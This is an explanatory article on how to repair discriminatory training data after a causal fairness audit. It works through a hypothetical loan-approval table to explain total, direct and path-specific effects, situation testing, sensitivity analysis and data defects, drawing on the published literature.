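# Repairing discriminatory training data after a causal audit

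## The problem: an audit finds discrimination, but does not say how to correct it

Training data are the past records from which a machine-learning model learns to predict or decide. In lending, hiring and university admissions, these records usually include people's decisions. If those people discriminated, a model that learns to imitate their decisions will tend to favour the same applicants. Researchers in algorithmic fairness can measure the discrimination in the records with a causal audit, which estimates how much a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, that must not be a reason to treat anyone worse) influenced a recorded outcome, and by what route. A repair is a change to the data meant to remove the discrimination that an audit found.

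Methods for detecting discrimination in data have advanced further than methods for correcting it. In their survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) concede that detection "does not easily translate into possible ways to perform correction". Yet Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that providers of high-risk AI systems are expected under recent regulation to show sufficient efforts at both detecting and mitigating bias, and must work out how themselves.

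Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loan applications, 500 from group 1 and 500 from group 2. Each record includes the applicant's income, high or low, and whether the bank approved the loan.

| Income | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: approvals | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 240 (80%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Low | 200 | 80 (40%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
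| All | 500 | 320 (64%) | 500 | 180 (36%) |

The bank approved loans for group 1 at a rate 28 percentage points higher than for the other group. Part of this gap comes from income, since more people in group 1 have high incomes. But at each of the two income levels, group 1's approval rate was still 20 points higher. If nothing else about the applicants explains that difference, an auditor will report the 20 points as discrimination.

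One way to correct the table is to raise group 2's approval rates to group 1's, which turns 100 refusals into approvals (40 among the high earners, 60 among the low) and brings group 2 up to 56%. Another is to lower group 1's rates to group 2's, which turns 100 approvals into refusals and brings group 1 down to 44%. Either change removes the 20 points, as do any number of compromises between them. Nothing in the audit shows which correction is better or which 100 people's decisions should change.

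### Causes, interventions and labels

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles. In the graph for the loan table, arrows run from group to income, from income to approval, and from group directly to approval. The last arrow represents the direct effect, which is the influence of the protected attribute on the outcome that passes through no other recorded variable. Income is a mediator because it carries part of the influence of group on approval. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains this vocabulary for newcomers. A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. Group is a confounder when we ask how income affects approval.

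An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it, and leaves the rest of the system running as before. In the usual do-operator notation, P(approved | do(income = high)) is the approval rate that would result from giving everyone a high income. This differs from the approval rate among people who already have one. The bank approved 360 of the 500 high earners, or 72%. If everyone had a high income, the half of the population in group 1 would be approved at a rate of 80% and the half in group 2 at 60%, which averages to 70%. The observed rate is two points higher because 300 of the 500 high earners belong to group 1. The calculation also assumes that the graph is correct. If parental wealth, which the bank never recorded, raised both income and the chance of approval, the 70% figure would be wrong.

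No arrow points into group. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) note in *Capuchin* that intervening on a variable with no causes in the graph gives the same result as observing it, so P(approved | do(group = 2)) is the 36% in the table. Tang, Zhang and Zhang point out that a randomised trial of race or sex is impossible, so the intervention is a calculation inside a model.

One can also force a value along only some of the arrows. A path-specific effect is the influence of the protected attribute along a chosen set of paths, and an auditor needs it when some routes are acceptable and others are not. An attribute is admissible if the protected attribute may legitimately influence the outcome through it, and inadmissible if such influence counts as discrimination. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44.3% of male applicants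 and 34.6% of female applicants were admitted. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants, and the figures within departments slightly favoured women. Salimi and colleagues treat the choice of department as admissible, in which case the gap is not evidence of discrimination against women. Someone who believed that the university had steered women towards those departments would treat the choice as inadmissible. The user has to decide, because the graph shows only which influences exist.

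Some repairs need a structural causal model, which adds to the graph an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and unobserved background factors. With these equations, we can ask whether the bank would have approved a particular applicant from group 2 had she belonged to group 1. To find out, we infer her background factors from her record, change her group, and recompute every variable that depends on it.

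The label, written Y, is the column that a model learns to predict. It can be a decision label, which records a choice by a person or an institution, such as approval, or an outcome label, which records a later event, such as repayment. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two in a model of credit where every applicant either would or would not repay, but the lender learns which only for the people it approved. In the loan table, the bank could know about repayment for at most 500 applicants, and this half is unrepresentative. High earners make up 75% of the approved applicants in group 1 and 67% in group 2, compared with 60% and 40% of all applicants in those groups. An audit of repayment records would therefore start from a population that the earlier discrimination had helped select.

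The causes of a model's prediction, written Ŷ, are the inputs that the model reads, which may not be the causes of Y. A model can discriminate even after training on records free of discrimination. Tang, Zhang and Zhang found that published causal audits often apply the graph drawn for Y to Ŷ without checking that it fits. They rewrote four causal definitions of fairness so that each refers to the recorded label. Adjusting a model's outputs changes Ŷ but does not repair the records.

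### Why deleting the column is not enough

One obvious fix is to delete the group column and train the model on the rest. This would work better on the loan table than its reputation suggests. With income as the only input, the model cannot treat two people with the same income differently. Its approval rates would be 72% for high earners and 28% for low earners.

Real datasets have more columns, such as the applicant's district. Suppose that nine in ten people in group 1 live in the north and nine in ten in group 2 live in the south, whatever their income, and that the bank never looked at districts. At each income level, the approval rate is still nearly 16 points higher in the north than in the south, and a model trained without the group column will learn that difference as though district mattered to lending. People from group 2 then end up about 13 points behind people from group 1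 with the same income, so deleting the group column has removed roughly a third of the original 20-point gap.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) called this redundant encoding and presented it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, works the same way and is older than machine learning. Amazon met the problem in an experimental system for scoring job applicants, trained on ten years of its own recruiting data. According to Salimi and colleagues, the team realised by 2015 that the system favoured men and edited it to ignore gender, but had no guarantee that the discrimination would not return by other means, and abandoned the project in 2017.

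Ceccon and colleagues measured this effect. They trained a classifier to predict sex from the other columns of Adult, an income dataset, and it scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they relabelled 20% of the high-income women in the training data as low-income and trained an income model without the sex column. On unaltered test data, the gap between how often the model recognised male and female high earners was 0.21, up from 0.08 with the original labels. On Folktables, an employment dataset whose other columns predict race much less reliably (0.68), the same kind of relabelling left the gap at 0.05. The harm therefore seems to come from the combination of biased labels and columns that predict the protected attribute well, and dropping the protected column removes neither.

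Deleting the stand-ins too would often remove information that is useful for legitimate reasons. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses an argument by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that withholding such variables often removes criteria with a justifiable bearing on the decision. Income is an example in the loan table. Group 2 makes up half of all applicants and 60% of the low earners, yet few people would want a lender to ignore income. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of credit history length, which helps a lender but also reveals age, and suggests trimming or adjusting such a column instead of removing it. Stand-ins are also hard to find. A column may correlate only weakly with group membership overall but have one rare value that reveals it, so Sharma's test looks at each column's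 most revealing value or range.

Even a careful list of stand-ins for protected attributes will probably miss something. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that resets an applicant's protected attributes and their close stand-ins to the privileged group's values, rescores the application, and flags it if the decision changes. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the two groups' selection rates substantially closer, but they did not reach legal parity because the features Barach had classed as merit still correlated with the protected attributes. Barach offers the tool as a way to detect and explain bias and does not call it an automated remedy.

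Deleting the group column also leaves the labels unchanged, so the model still learns from the bank's 320 refusals in group 2. Without that column, nobody can repeat the audit.

### The loop of Tang, Zhang and Zhang

Tang, Zhang and Zhang sort questions of fairness by what they are about and assign each kind a task. Questions about the process that generated the data call for detecting discrimination. Questions about a model's predictions call for regulating how the algorithm uses the data. Questions about the later impact of decisions call for compensating for remaining inequality through outside effort, such as public investment in the education of a disadvantaged community.

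A flowchart connects the three stages. The first step is to check whether the available data are free of historical discrimination. If they are, they go to the prediction stage. If not, they go to a stage described as bias quantification "with potential correction". The prediction stage assumes clean data, on the reasoning that there is little merit in keeping Ŷ close to Y, even under a fairness constraint, when Y is itself contaminated. The impact stage combines the clean data and fair predictions with what parties other than the decision maker can contribute. If conditions permit, the sequence then restarts on newly collected data, with an audit that also tests whether the last round's efforts worked.

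For the loan table, the bank answers "no" to the opening question, measures 20 points of discrimination, and reaches "potential correction" without a method for making one.

The paper makes a modest claim for the loop, arguing that considering the stages together can take fairness analysis beyond finding bias and towards correcting it. It considers it fruitless to adjust predictions on a fixed dataset and hope that the bias in the data will go away. Instead, it recommends an effort to "explore the possibility of inducing a fair data generating process in the future". It does not claim that repeated rounds must end in fair data, and it says explicitly that one need not satisfy each stage before working on the next. It provides no repair algorithm and no rule for choosing which records to change or what to put in them. The conclusion leaves methods for evaluating and guaranteeing such efforts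 to future research, and identifies correction as the area of greatest need.

The prediction stage needs clean data, but a bank that has just failed the audit has none. This is less of a problem if correction applies mainly to next year's records, as the authors seem to favor. They are wary of methods that work "against" the process behind the data by removing an arrow from the graph, since society does not change abruptly and much of the process lies outside any one institution's control. This reasoning only partly applies to the bank, because the arrow from group directly to approval is the bank's own conduct, which it could stop tomorrow, while the arrow from group to income is not.

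### Three meanings of repair

Papers that promise to repair or correct biased data have at least three different projects in mind.

The first is to rewrite the records until they look like data from a world without the discrimination. Capuchin (Salimi and colleagues) takes a table, a protected attribute, an outcome and a list of admissible attributes. It inserts or removes records until the table could pass for a sample from the fair-world distribution, the one the data would have had if the protected attribute acted only through admissible attributes. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) credits the work that introduced Capuchin's fairness criterion with being the first to formalise fairness as a database repair problem. Work on this approach continues. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) changes values inside individual records, and illustrates the risk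 of a crude repair with a dataset on hiring for manual labour, in which employers preferred men regardless of strength. A crude repair can break the link between sex and hiring by making all the women in the table weak and all the men strong. A better repair keeps the distribution of strength and changes the hiring decisions.

Definitions of the fair world differ. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) mostly uses a stricter one, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome by any route. For the loan table, that would mean changing incomes as well as approvals so that both groups have the same overall approval rate. If income is admissible, group 2 keeps its lower incomes and therefore a lower overall approval rate. The stricter definition comes from *What Is Fairness?* (2022), which distinguishes it from a counterfactual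 about a single applicant. The counterfactual changes her group under the world's existing causal relations, whereas the fair world changes those relations and leaves her group the same.

Rewritten records are used to train models. Changing "refused" to "approved" in an old file does not give the applicant a loan, and this literature mostly leaves aside how to compensate the people the bank wronged. Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that repair is "once-for-all", meaning that the repaired table can be used for any later model. This is less of an advantage when the bank's new decisions keep becoming training data, because last year's repair does not correct the next batch of records.

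The second project is to estimate the labels that unbiased decision-makers would have given the actual applicants. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that everyone has an unbiased label, and that the people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate and departed from the unbiased ones only as much as their bias required. They then give some records more weight in training than others, which in effect recovers the unbiased labels without changing any entry in the table. They regard this as a legal advantage, because a court might see training on altered labels as training on falsified data. The user must first define "unbiased". Choosing equal approval rates, for example, means assuming that unbiased decision-makers would have approved both groups at the same rate.

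*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses a simpler model, in which biased deciders turn each deserved approval in the disadvantaged group into a refusal with some fixed probability. If group 2 deserved the same approval rates as group 1 in the loan table, the bank wrongly refused a quarter of group 2's deserving high earners (approving 60% instead of 80%) and half of its deserving low earners (20% instead of 40%). No single probability fits both figures, so either group 1's rates are the wrong benchmark or the bias was worse for low earners, and the table doesn't show which.

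The third project changes the process that produces future records and leaves existing records unchanged. *Tier Balancing* takes this approach. It targets a hidden variable, the applicant's underlying socio-economic position, which rises or falls with each lending decision and each repayment. *Tier Balancing* seeks a sequence of decisions after which that position no longer depends on group, and proves that one round of decisions cannot in general achieve this. A bank pursuing this goal would change whom it lends to, or support measures that raise incomes in group 2, and would check later applications for the result.

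Repair methods differ in which of the three they attempt, and succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at another. A bank could rewrite its old table perfectly and go on lending as before, or reform its lending and still train next year's model on the old refusals. Each also requires different evidence. A rewritten table can be checked against the fair world that its makers specified. Estimated unbiased labels stand for judgements that nobody made, so their credibility depends largely on the assumptions behind them. A changed process can't be evaluated until new applicants arrive.

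## Auditing the data: which effect, on which variable

To correct its records, a bank has to know how large a difference it is removing and how that difference arose. The loan table supports more than one answer because group can influence approval directly or through income, and an auditor can examine either the bank's recorded decisions or the predictions of a model trained on them.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

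Let A stand for the applicant's group, W for income and Y for the recorded decision, with Y = 1 for an approval. The total effect compares the approval rate if everyone belonged to group 1 with the rate if everyone belonged to group 2, letting incomes change accordingly:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 2))

No variable in the graph causes group, so these are the two observed rates, and the total effect is 64 − 36 = 28 points.

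For the direct effect, group has to change while income stays where it was. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes his cue from a US appeals court, which in 1996 asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". His natural direct effect changes the protected attribute but holds each mediator at the value it would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect does the reverse, changing the mediator and leaving the protected attribute alone. In the loan graph, with sums over the income levels w, the formulas are:

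DE = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, w) − P(Y = 1 | A = 2, w)] × P(w | A = 2)

IE = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 2, w) × [P(w | A = 1) − P(w | A = 2)]

If group 2 kept its incomes but had group 1's approval rates at each income level, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56% of its applicants would be approved. The bank approved 36%, so the direct effect is 20 points. If group 2 instead had group 1's incomes but kept its own approval rates, 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% would be approved, so the effect through income is 8 points.

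The indirect effect is the 8-point gap that would remain if the bank applied group 2's approval rates to everyone. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) describe the direct effect as the expected change in decisions if someone told the bank that its group 2 applicants came from group 1. They report discrimination when either effect exceeds a threshold that depends on the law, and give 5 points as the figure in British sex-discrimination legislation of 1975.

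The two parts add up to 28 because the bank favoured group 1 by the same 20 points at both income levels. If it had approved 90% of group 1's high earners instead of 80%, the total effect would be 34 points, the direct effect 24 and the indirect effect still 8, leaving 2 points unaccounted for. This gap arises because a high income now raises approval more in group 1, which also has more high earners. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give a decomposition that still works here: the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 2. Giving group 1 the incomes of group 2 would lower its approval rate from 70% to 60%, and 24 − (−10) = 34. In linear models, simply adding the direct and indirect effects also gives the total. The direct effect also depends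 on whose incomes the auditor uses. It is 24 points with group 2's incomes and 26 with group 1's, so anyone who reports a single figure should say which incomes it assumes.

The audit's result also depends on which columns the auditor holds fixed. Zhang, Wu and Wu's *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (2016) describes a hypothetical university where men and women with the same test score and choice of subject have identical chances of admission. Comparing applicants by test score alone still shows women's admission rate 10 percentage points lower, for the same reason as at Berkeley. To avoid this error, the auditor needs to hold fixed a set of variables that blocks every connection between sex and admission except the direct arrow, and that includes no consequence of the decision. The decision's direct causes other than sex always form such a set.

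In their second example, men and women have equal admission rates overall and within each subject. But among applicants with low test scores, women's admission rate is 5 or 6 percentage points lower than that of men in the same subject, and among those with high scores it is 10 points higher. The average direct effect is almost zero, so a repair guided by it would leave both differences in place.

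The indirect effect has a similar weakness, because it lumps together every route through other variables. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which sex influences both education, a fair reason to prefer a candidate, and hobbies, an unfair one. With π for the set of routes that the auditor wants to count, the path-specific effect is:

PSE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1 along π)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 2))

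To compute it, the auditor goes through the variables that the protected attribute directly causes. If the arrow into a variable begins a route in π, that variable behaves as it would in group 1. The others behave as they would in group 2. For the route from group through district (D) to approval, this gives:

PSE = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 2, w, d) × P(d | A = 1) × P(w | A = 2) − P(Y = 1 | A = 2)

In the bank's records, this effect is zero. The bank never looked at districts, so applicants of the same group and income have the same chances wherever they live. The gap of nearly 16 points between north and south is therefore not an effect of district. If a northern address had added 5 points to every applicant's chances, the effect along this route would be 4 points, because 90% of group 1 lives in the north and only 10% of group 2 does.

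### When the data cannot settle a path-specific effect

This recipe fails when one variable would have to behave in both ways at once. Add education to the loan graph, so that it affects approval by two routes:

group → education → approval

group → education → income → approval

Suppose the auditor accepts income as a reason for refusal but objects to the bank's preference for graduates. The effect of interest then runs from group through education to the bank's decision, without passing through income. To compute it, the auditor must use the education each applicant would have had in group 1 when modelling how the bank treats her degree, and the education she would have had in group 2 when modelling her income. This makes education a recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains the name: like a witness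 who "changes the story", the variable behaves as if group had changed for one path but not for the other.

In general, a recanting witness is a variable on a path in π that also leads to the outcome by a path outside π. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that, in a graph without hidden variables, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no such witness. In such a graph, the data always determine the direct effect, because its path has no intermediate variable that could be a witness.

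Exactly the same data can be consistent with a positive or a negative effect along the upper route. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 have degrees, and that a degree raises the chance of approval by 10 points for people with a typical non-graduate's income and by 30 points for people with a typical graduate's income. In one case, everyone in group 2 who has a degree would also have one in group 1, and a further 20% of group 2 would gain one. Those people keep their non-graduate incomes, so the effect is 20% of 10, or plus 2 points. In the other case, 40% of group 2 would gain a degree by belonging to group 1 and 20% would lose theirs, so the effect is 40% of 10 minus 20% of 30, or minus 2 points. Even an experiment that could assign people to groups would not distinguish the two cases, because nobody can observe the same person's education in both groups.

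The auditor can avoid this problem by asking a different question, one that treats both routes through education as inadmissible or both as admissible. The data then determine the answer. But this means changing a moral judgement to make the question answerable, and the auditor should at least say so.

Another way around this is to replace the unobservable value with a random draw, called a recanting twin, from the values that similar people would have. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared the resulting effects with the true ones in 320 simulated settings. Disagreement rates ranged from 5% to 43% on the sign of an effect, and from 15% to 56% on which path mattered more. The settings were deliberately hard, with paths that could help some people and harm others. The signs agree if each path works in the same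 direction for everyone, but an auditor rarely knows whether it does. A repair based on the wrong sign would take approvals away from the people it was meant to help.

### Auditing a single applicant's case

A repair that rewrites individual labels needs evidence about single refusals. Situation testing, originally a legal tool, looks for it case by case. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, start from its data-mining version. Take a complainant, say a woman whom a bank refused. Find the k women whose records are closest to hers (the control group) and the k men whose records are closest to hers (the test group), leaving sex out of the measure of closeness. Then subtract the men's refusal rate, pₜ, from the women's, p꜀. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, usually zero, the case counts as potential discrimination. It is statistically significant at the 5%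 level if the tolerance also lies below

p꜀ − pₜ − 1.645 × √([p꜀(1 − p꜀) + pₜ(1 − pₜ)] / k)

Counterfactual situation testing changes only how the test group is chosen. It uses a structural causal model to work out what the woman's salary and savings would have been had she been a man, then selects men who resemble that imagined applicant.

Choosing between these two test groups means choosing a comparator, the person whose treatment serves as the benchmark for the complainant's. In *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of Clara, a researcher and mother whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike, the all-else-equal comparator, also had 12 papers and was also denied tenure, so Clara has no case if she is compared with him. Vincent had 18 papers and got tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent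 is the comparator who accounts for the effects of belonging to the group, and the difference in treatment gives her a case.

The argument for adjusting comes from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. She holds that race and sex shape people's opportunities so thoroughly that a white person with an identical record is not what a Black applicant would have been if white. She is suspicious of all causal modelling in this area, whereas Alvarez and Ruggieri want better causal models. They do not claim that the adjusted comparator is always right.

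In the loan table, the two comparators measure different effects. Matching each group 2 applicant with group 1 applicants on the same income always gives a difference of 20 points, which is the direct effect. For the adjusted comparison, assume that nobody would earn less if they belonged to group 1. Then 100 of group 2's 300 low earners would have high incomes, and their chance of approval would rise from 20% to 80%. Everyone else in group 2 would gain 20 points. The table does not show who the 100 people are, but the average gain is 28 points, which is the total effect. An auditor who has declared income admissible should therefore not adjust it, because that would count an accepted influence as discrimination. Adjusting only the inadmissible attributes would be consistent with that declaration.

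The experiments in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* show how much this matters. Alvarez and Ruggieri generated 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and built a penalty against women into salaries and account balances. A fixed rule then decided each application from those two figures alone. With 15 people in each comparison group, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women. The counterfactual version flagged the same 55 and 233 more. In those additional cases, the women in the control groups earned about $86,000 on average, and the rule refused 92% of them and 99% of the men with similar finances. The men in the adjusted comparison earned about $97,000, and the rule refused 5% of them. The additional cases therefore reflect unequal finances that the rule carried over into its decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a bank might defend its use of those finances in court, and they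 describe their results as initial evidence that still has to withstand legal argument.

Ordinary situation testing also flagged 45 women as unfairly favoured, nearly as many as the 55 it flagged as unfairly treated. The rule did not use sex, so both sets of flags probably come from applicants near the cut-off whose neighbours happened to fall on different sides of it. A bank that changed labels based on such flags would mostly be responding to noise.

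The second dataset describes 21,790 real law school applicants, but Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the admission rule themselves, using the typical grades and test scores of entrants to a top US school. With 15 people in each group again, the counterfactual version flagged 256 non-white applicants for racial discrimination and the ordinary version flagged 33. For sex, the counts were 78 and 77. The counterfactual version found 8 cases of discrimination against non-white women when it tested for race and sex separately and required both, but 130 when it treated non-white women as a single protected group. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises only claims of the first kind. None of these counts measures accuracy, since the method takes its causal model as given and nobody knows the true number of cases.

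### The recorded label and the model's prediction

Alvarez and Ruggieri knew exactly which inputs their decision rules used. Auditors often know less, and a graph drawn for the label Y can then mislead them about the prediction Ŷ. Tang and colleagues show the problem with a simplified example from basketball, in which sex influences height, height determines a player's position on court, and position determines the points scored in a season:

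sex → height → position → points

An analyst trains a regression to predict points from the other three columns, so the graph for the prediction has an arrow from each column straight to predicted points. An auditor who keeps the original chain and only replaces "points" with "predicted points" assumes from the start that sex has no direct effect, even though the regression may use sex directly. A model that instead infers points step by step along the chain would have the same graph as the real process. A matching graph is not enough, though, because the model's equations could still differ from the auditor's.

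For repair, it is more dangerous to mistake an audit of the predictions Ŷ for an audit of the labels Y. When a model learns from the loan table without the group column, its predictions show no direct effect of group and a total effect of just under 9 points, while the labels keep their direct effect of 20 points. Both audits are correct, but only an audit of Y can justify changing Y. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can draw a proper graph for Ŷ, but that graph describes how an algorithm works, not the events behind the records.

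### Which graph an audit needs

Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways to read a graph, even one of the right variable: an algorithm may have recovered it from the data, people may believe it from background knowledge, or it may depict an ideal world without discrimination. An audit needs a graph of the world as it is, so it can use a recovered graph or a believed one. In the ideal graph for the loan table, no arrow runs from group to approval, so an auditor who used it would assume away the 20 points. The ideal graph is useful later, for deciding what the corrected records should look like.

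A causal graph can be wrong whether it was recovered from data or assumed, for instance because it omits a hidden cause, and the choice of graph can decide the result. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the effect of sex on income in the Adult dataset under two sets of assumptions. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, about 16 points of a 19-point gap were a direct effect. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was 17 points. The direct effect was then about zero, and nearly all of the gap was due to confounding by family relationship.

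The second analysis is hard to accept because it treats the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", as a confounder. This assumes that a person's sex has no influence on which of the two they are. The arithmetic is sound in both analyses, though, and the choice of graph determines whether repairing the data removes most of the gap or almost none of it.

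## Testing whether the finding can bear a correction

If something other than discrimination produced the 20-point direct effect, a repair will put discrimination into records that had none. Before the bank changes any label, it needs to know what else could have generated the same table.

### An unrecorded credit history

Suppose the loan officers never considered group but looked at income and whether the applicant had a long credit history, which the table omits. They approved 90% of high earners with a long history and 30% of those without one. For low earners, the rates were 70% and 10%. Long histories were more common in group 1, where 5/6 of high earners and 1/2 of low earners had one, compared with 1/2 and 1/6 in group 2.

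| Applicants | Long history: approved | Short history: approved | All: approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high income | 225 of 250 | 15 of 50 | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Group 2, high income | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Group 1, low income | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Group 2, low income | 35 of 50 | 25 of 250 | 60 of 300 (20%) |

The last column is the original loan table, but now group has no direct effect. An auditor who has only the recorded columns cannot distinguish this bank from one that discriminated.

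Suppose the bank repairs the table anyway and turns 100 of group 2's refusals into approvals, choosing at random within each income level. About 91 of those 100 people would have short histories. Among high earners with short histories, the approval rate would rise to 65% in group 2 and stay at 30% in group 1. If credit history were later added to the repaired table, a model trained on it could learn to favour group 2.

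Whether this clears the bank depends on why group 2 has shorter histories. If earlier lenders turned people away for belonging to group 2, an auditor may well class credit history as inadmissible. The 20 points are then a path-specific effect through credit history, and the original target (equal approval rates at each income) is right, even though the loan officers treated nobody differently. Past discrimination could also explain only part of the gap. Suppose that without it, 2/3 of group 2's high earners and 1/3 of its low earners would have had long histories. The bank would then have approved 70% of the group's high earners and 30% of its low earners, so 10 of the 20 points need correcting. To work this out, the bank would have to know both the applicants' histories and how past lending shaped them.

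Some repair methods model the missing attribute as a hidden variable. The method in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* requires that variable to be independent of the protected attribute, but credit history, the missing attribute here, is not.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Nobody can list every unrecorded cause, but the bank can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to erase the finding. At a given income, the gap that a hidden yes-or-no trait explains equals its effect on approval multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. For credit history, that is 60 percentage points × 1/3 = 20 points. A trait that raised approval by 30 points would have to be 67 points more common in group 1 to explain the same gap. A trait that raised it by less than 20 points could not explain the whole gap, even if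 everyone in group 1 had it and nobody in the other group did.

High income raises approval by 40 points and is 20 points more common in group 1, which gives the 8-point indirect effect. A hidden trait that affected approval as much as income does, and differed as much between the groups, would therefore account for 8 of the 20 points, leaving 12.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the idea back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a strength for the hidden cause, re-estimates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 applicants, the bank's estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a hidden cause worth 14 points would be enough. An expert must then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible,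 because the analyst generally cannot estimate the strength of an unrecorded cause from the data.

Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this procedure to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a model would have made the same prediction about a person had she belonged to another group. They built a predictor that meets this requirement if their causal graph is right and there are no hidden confounders. They then fitted a second model in which hidden causes make the unexplained parts of the input variables correlate, up to a chosen limit. They used this model to generate each person's record as it would have been in another group, and measured how much the predictor's output changed.

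When the task was to predict US law students' first-year grades, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9. Negative correlations raised unfairness less than positive ones. A 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar curve. In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors differently, by their distance from the fair predictor's output, so the comparison is loose. Their hidden causes also linked only the inputs to one another and did not affect the label. A bank can use the same procedure, but it can infer little from these results about whether its own finding is safe.

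### Missing people, wrong labels and reversed arrows

Besides hidden causes, three other defects in the data can make an audit go wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) looked for them in 14 standard fairness datasets. In 69% of the datasets, the label stands in for something that nobody measured directly. In 85%, part of the relevant population is missing. Also in 85%, the decision-maker's own policies affect the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and then records more defaults in that group. Every dataset had at least one defect, and about 60% had all three.

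Missing records can create a gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose the branch that serves group 1 threw away 100 refused applications from high earners and 200 from low earners. With those files restored, group 1's approval rates are 60% for high earners (240 of 400) and 20% for low earners (80 of 400). Group 2 has the same rates, so there is nothing to repair.

Missing people can also hide discrimination. If a clerk talked 100 low earners in group 2 out of applying, the true approval rate for that group's low earners is 60 of 400, or 15%, and the gap at low income is 25 points. Equal treatment would have required 100 more approvals among the 400, but repairing the table adds only 60 because the discouraged people have no record to correct. Fawkes and colleagues describe the extreme case of a firm whose hiring figures can look fair because women know not to apply. An audit of repayment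 records has a similar problem, because refused applicants have no repayment records.

The pattern of labeling errors matters more than their number. If clerks entered 5% of all decisions wrongly at random, the errors would shrink the measured gap between the groups, and the 20 points observed would reflect a true gap of about 22. But 80 errors could have produced the entire finding if clerks entered 40 approved high earners from group 2 as refused and 40 refused low earners from group 1 as approved. The true approval rates would then be 80% for high earners and 20% for low earners in both groups. The right repair would be to correct those 80 entries, but no statistical method could identify them from the table.

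Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of worst-case reasoning. The analyst draws the defect as part of a causal graph and states how much of it to allow. A solver then searches all the causal models that fit the data for the highest and lowest possible values of a fairness measure. They tested a model trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing, the upper bound on unfairness reached its maximum possible value. The small number of high-earning women in Adult helps explain this result. About a third of the people in the dataset are women and only 11% of those have high incomes, so wrong labels in 5% of the records could affect every high-earning woman.

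These are worst cases for a model's predictions, and real errors rarely fall where they would do the most harm. Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes too much. In a reanalysis of COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, removing one arrow from the graph was enough to determine the false negative rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with few assumptions, so that the analyst can see which added ones most affect the result.

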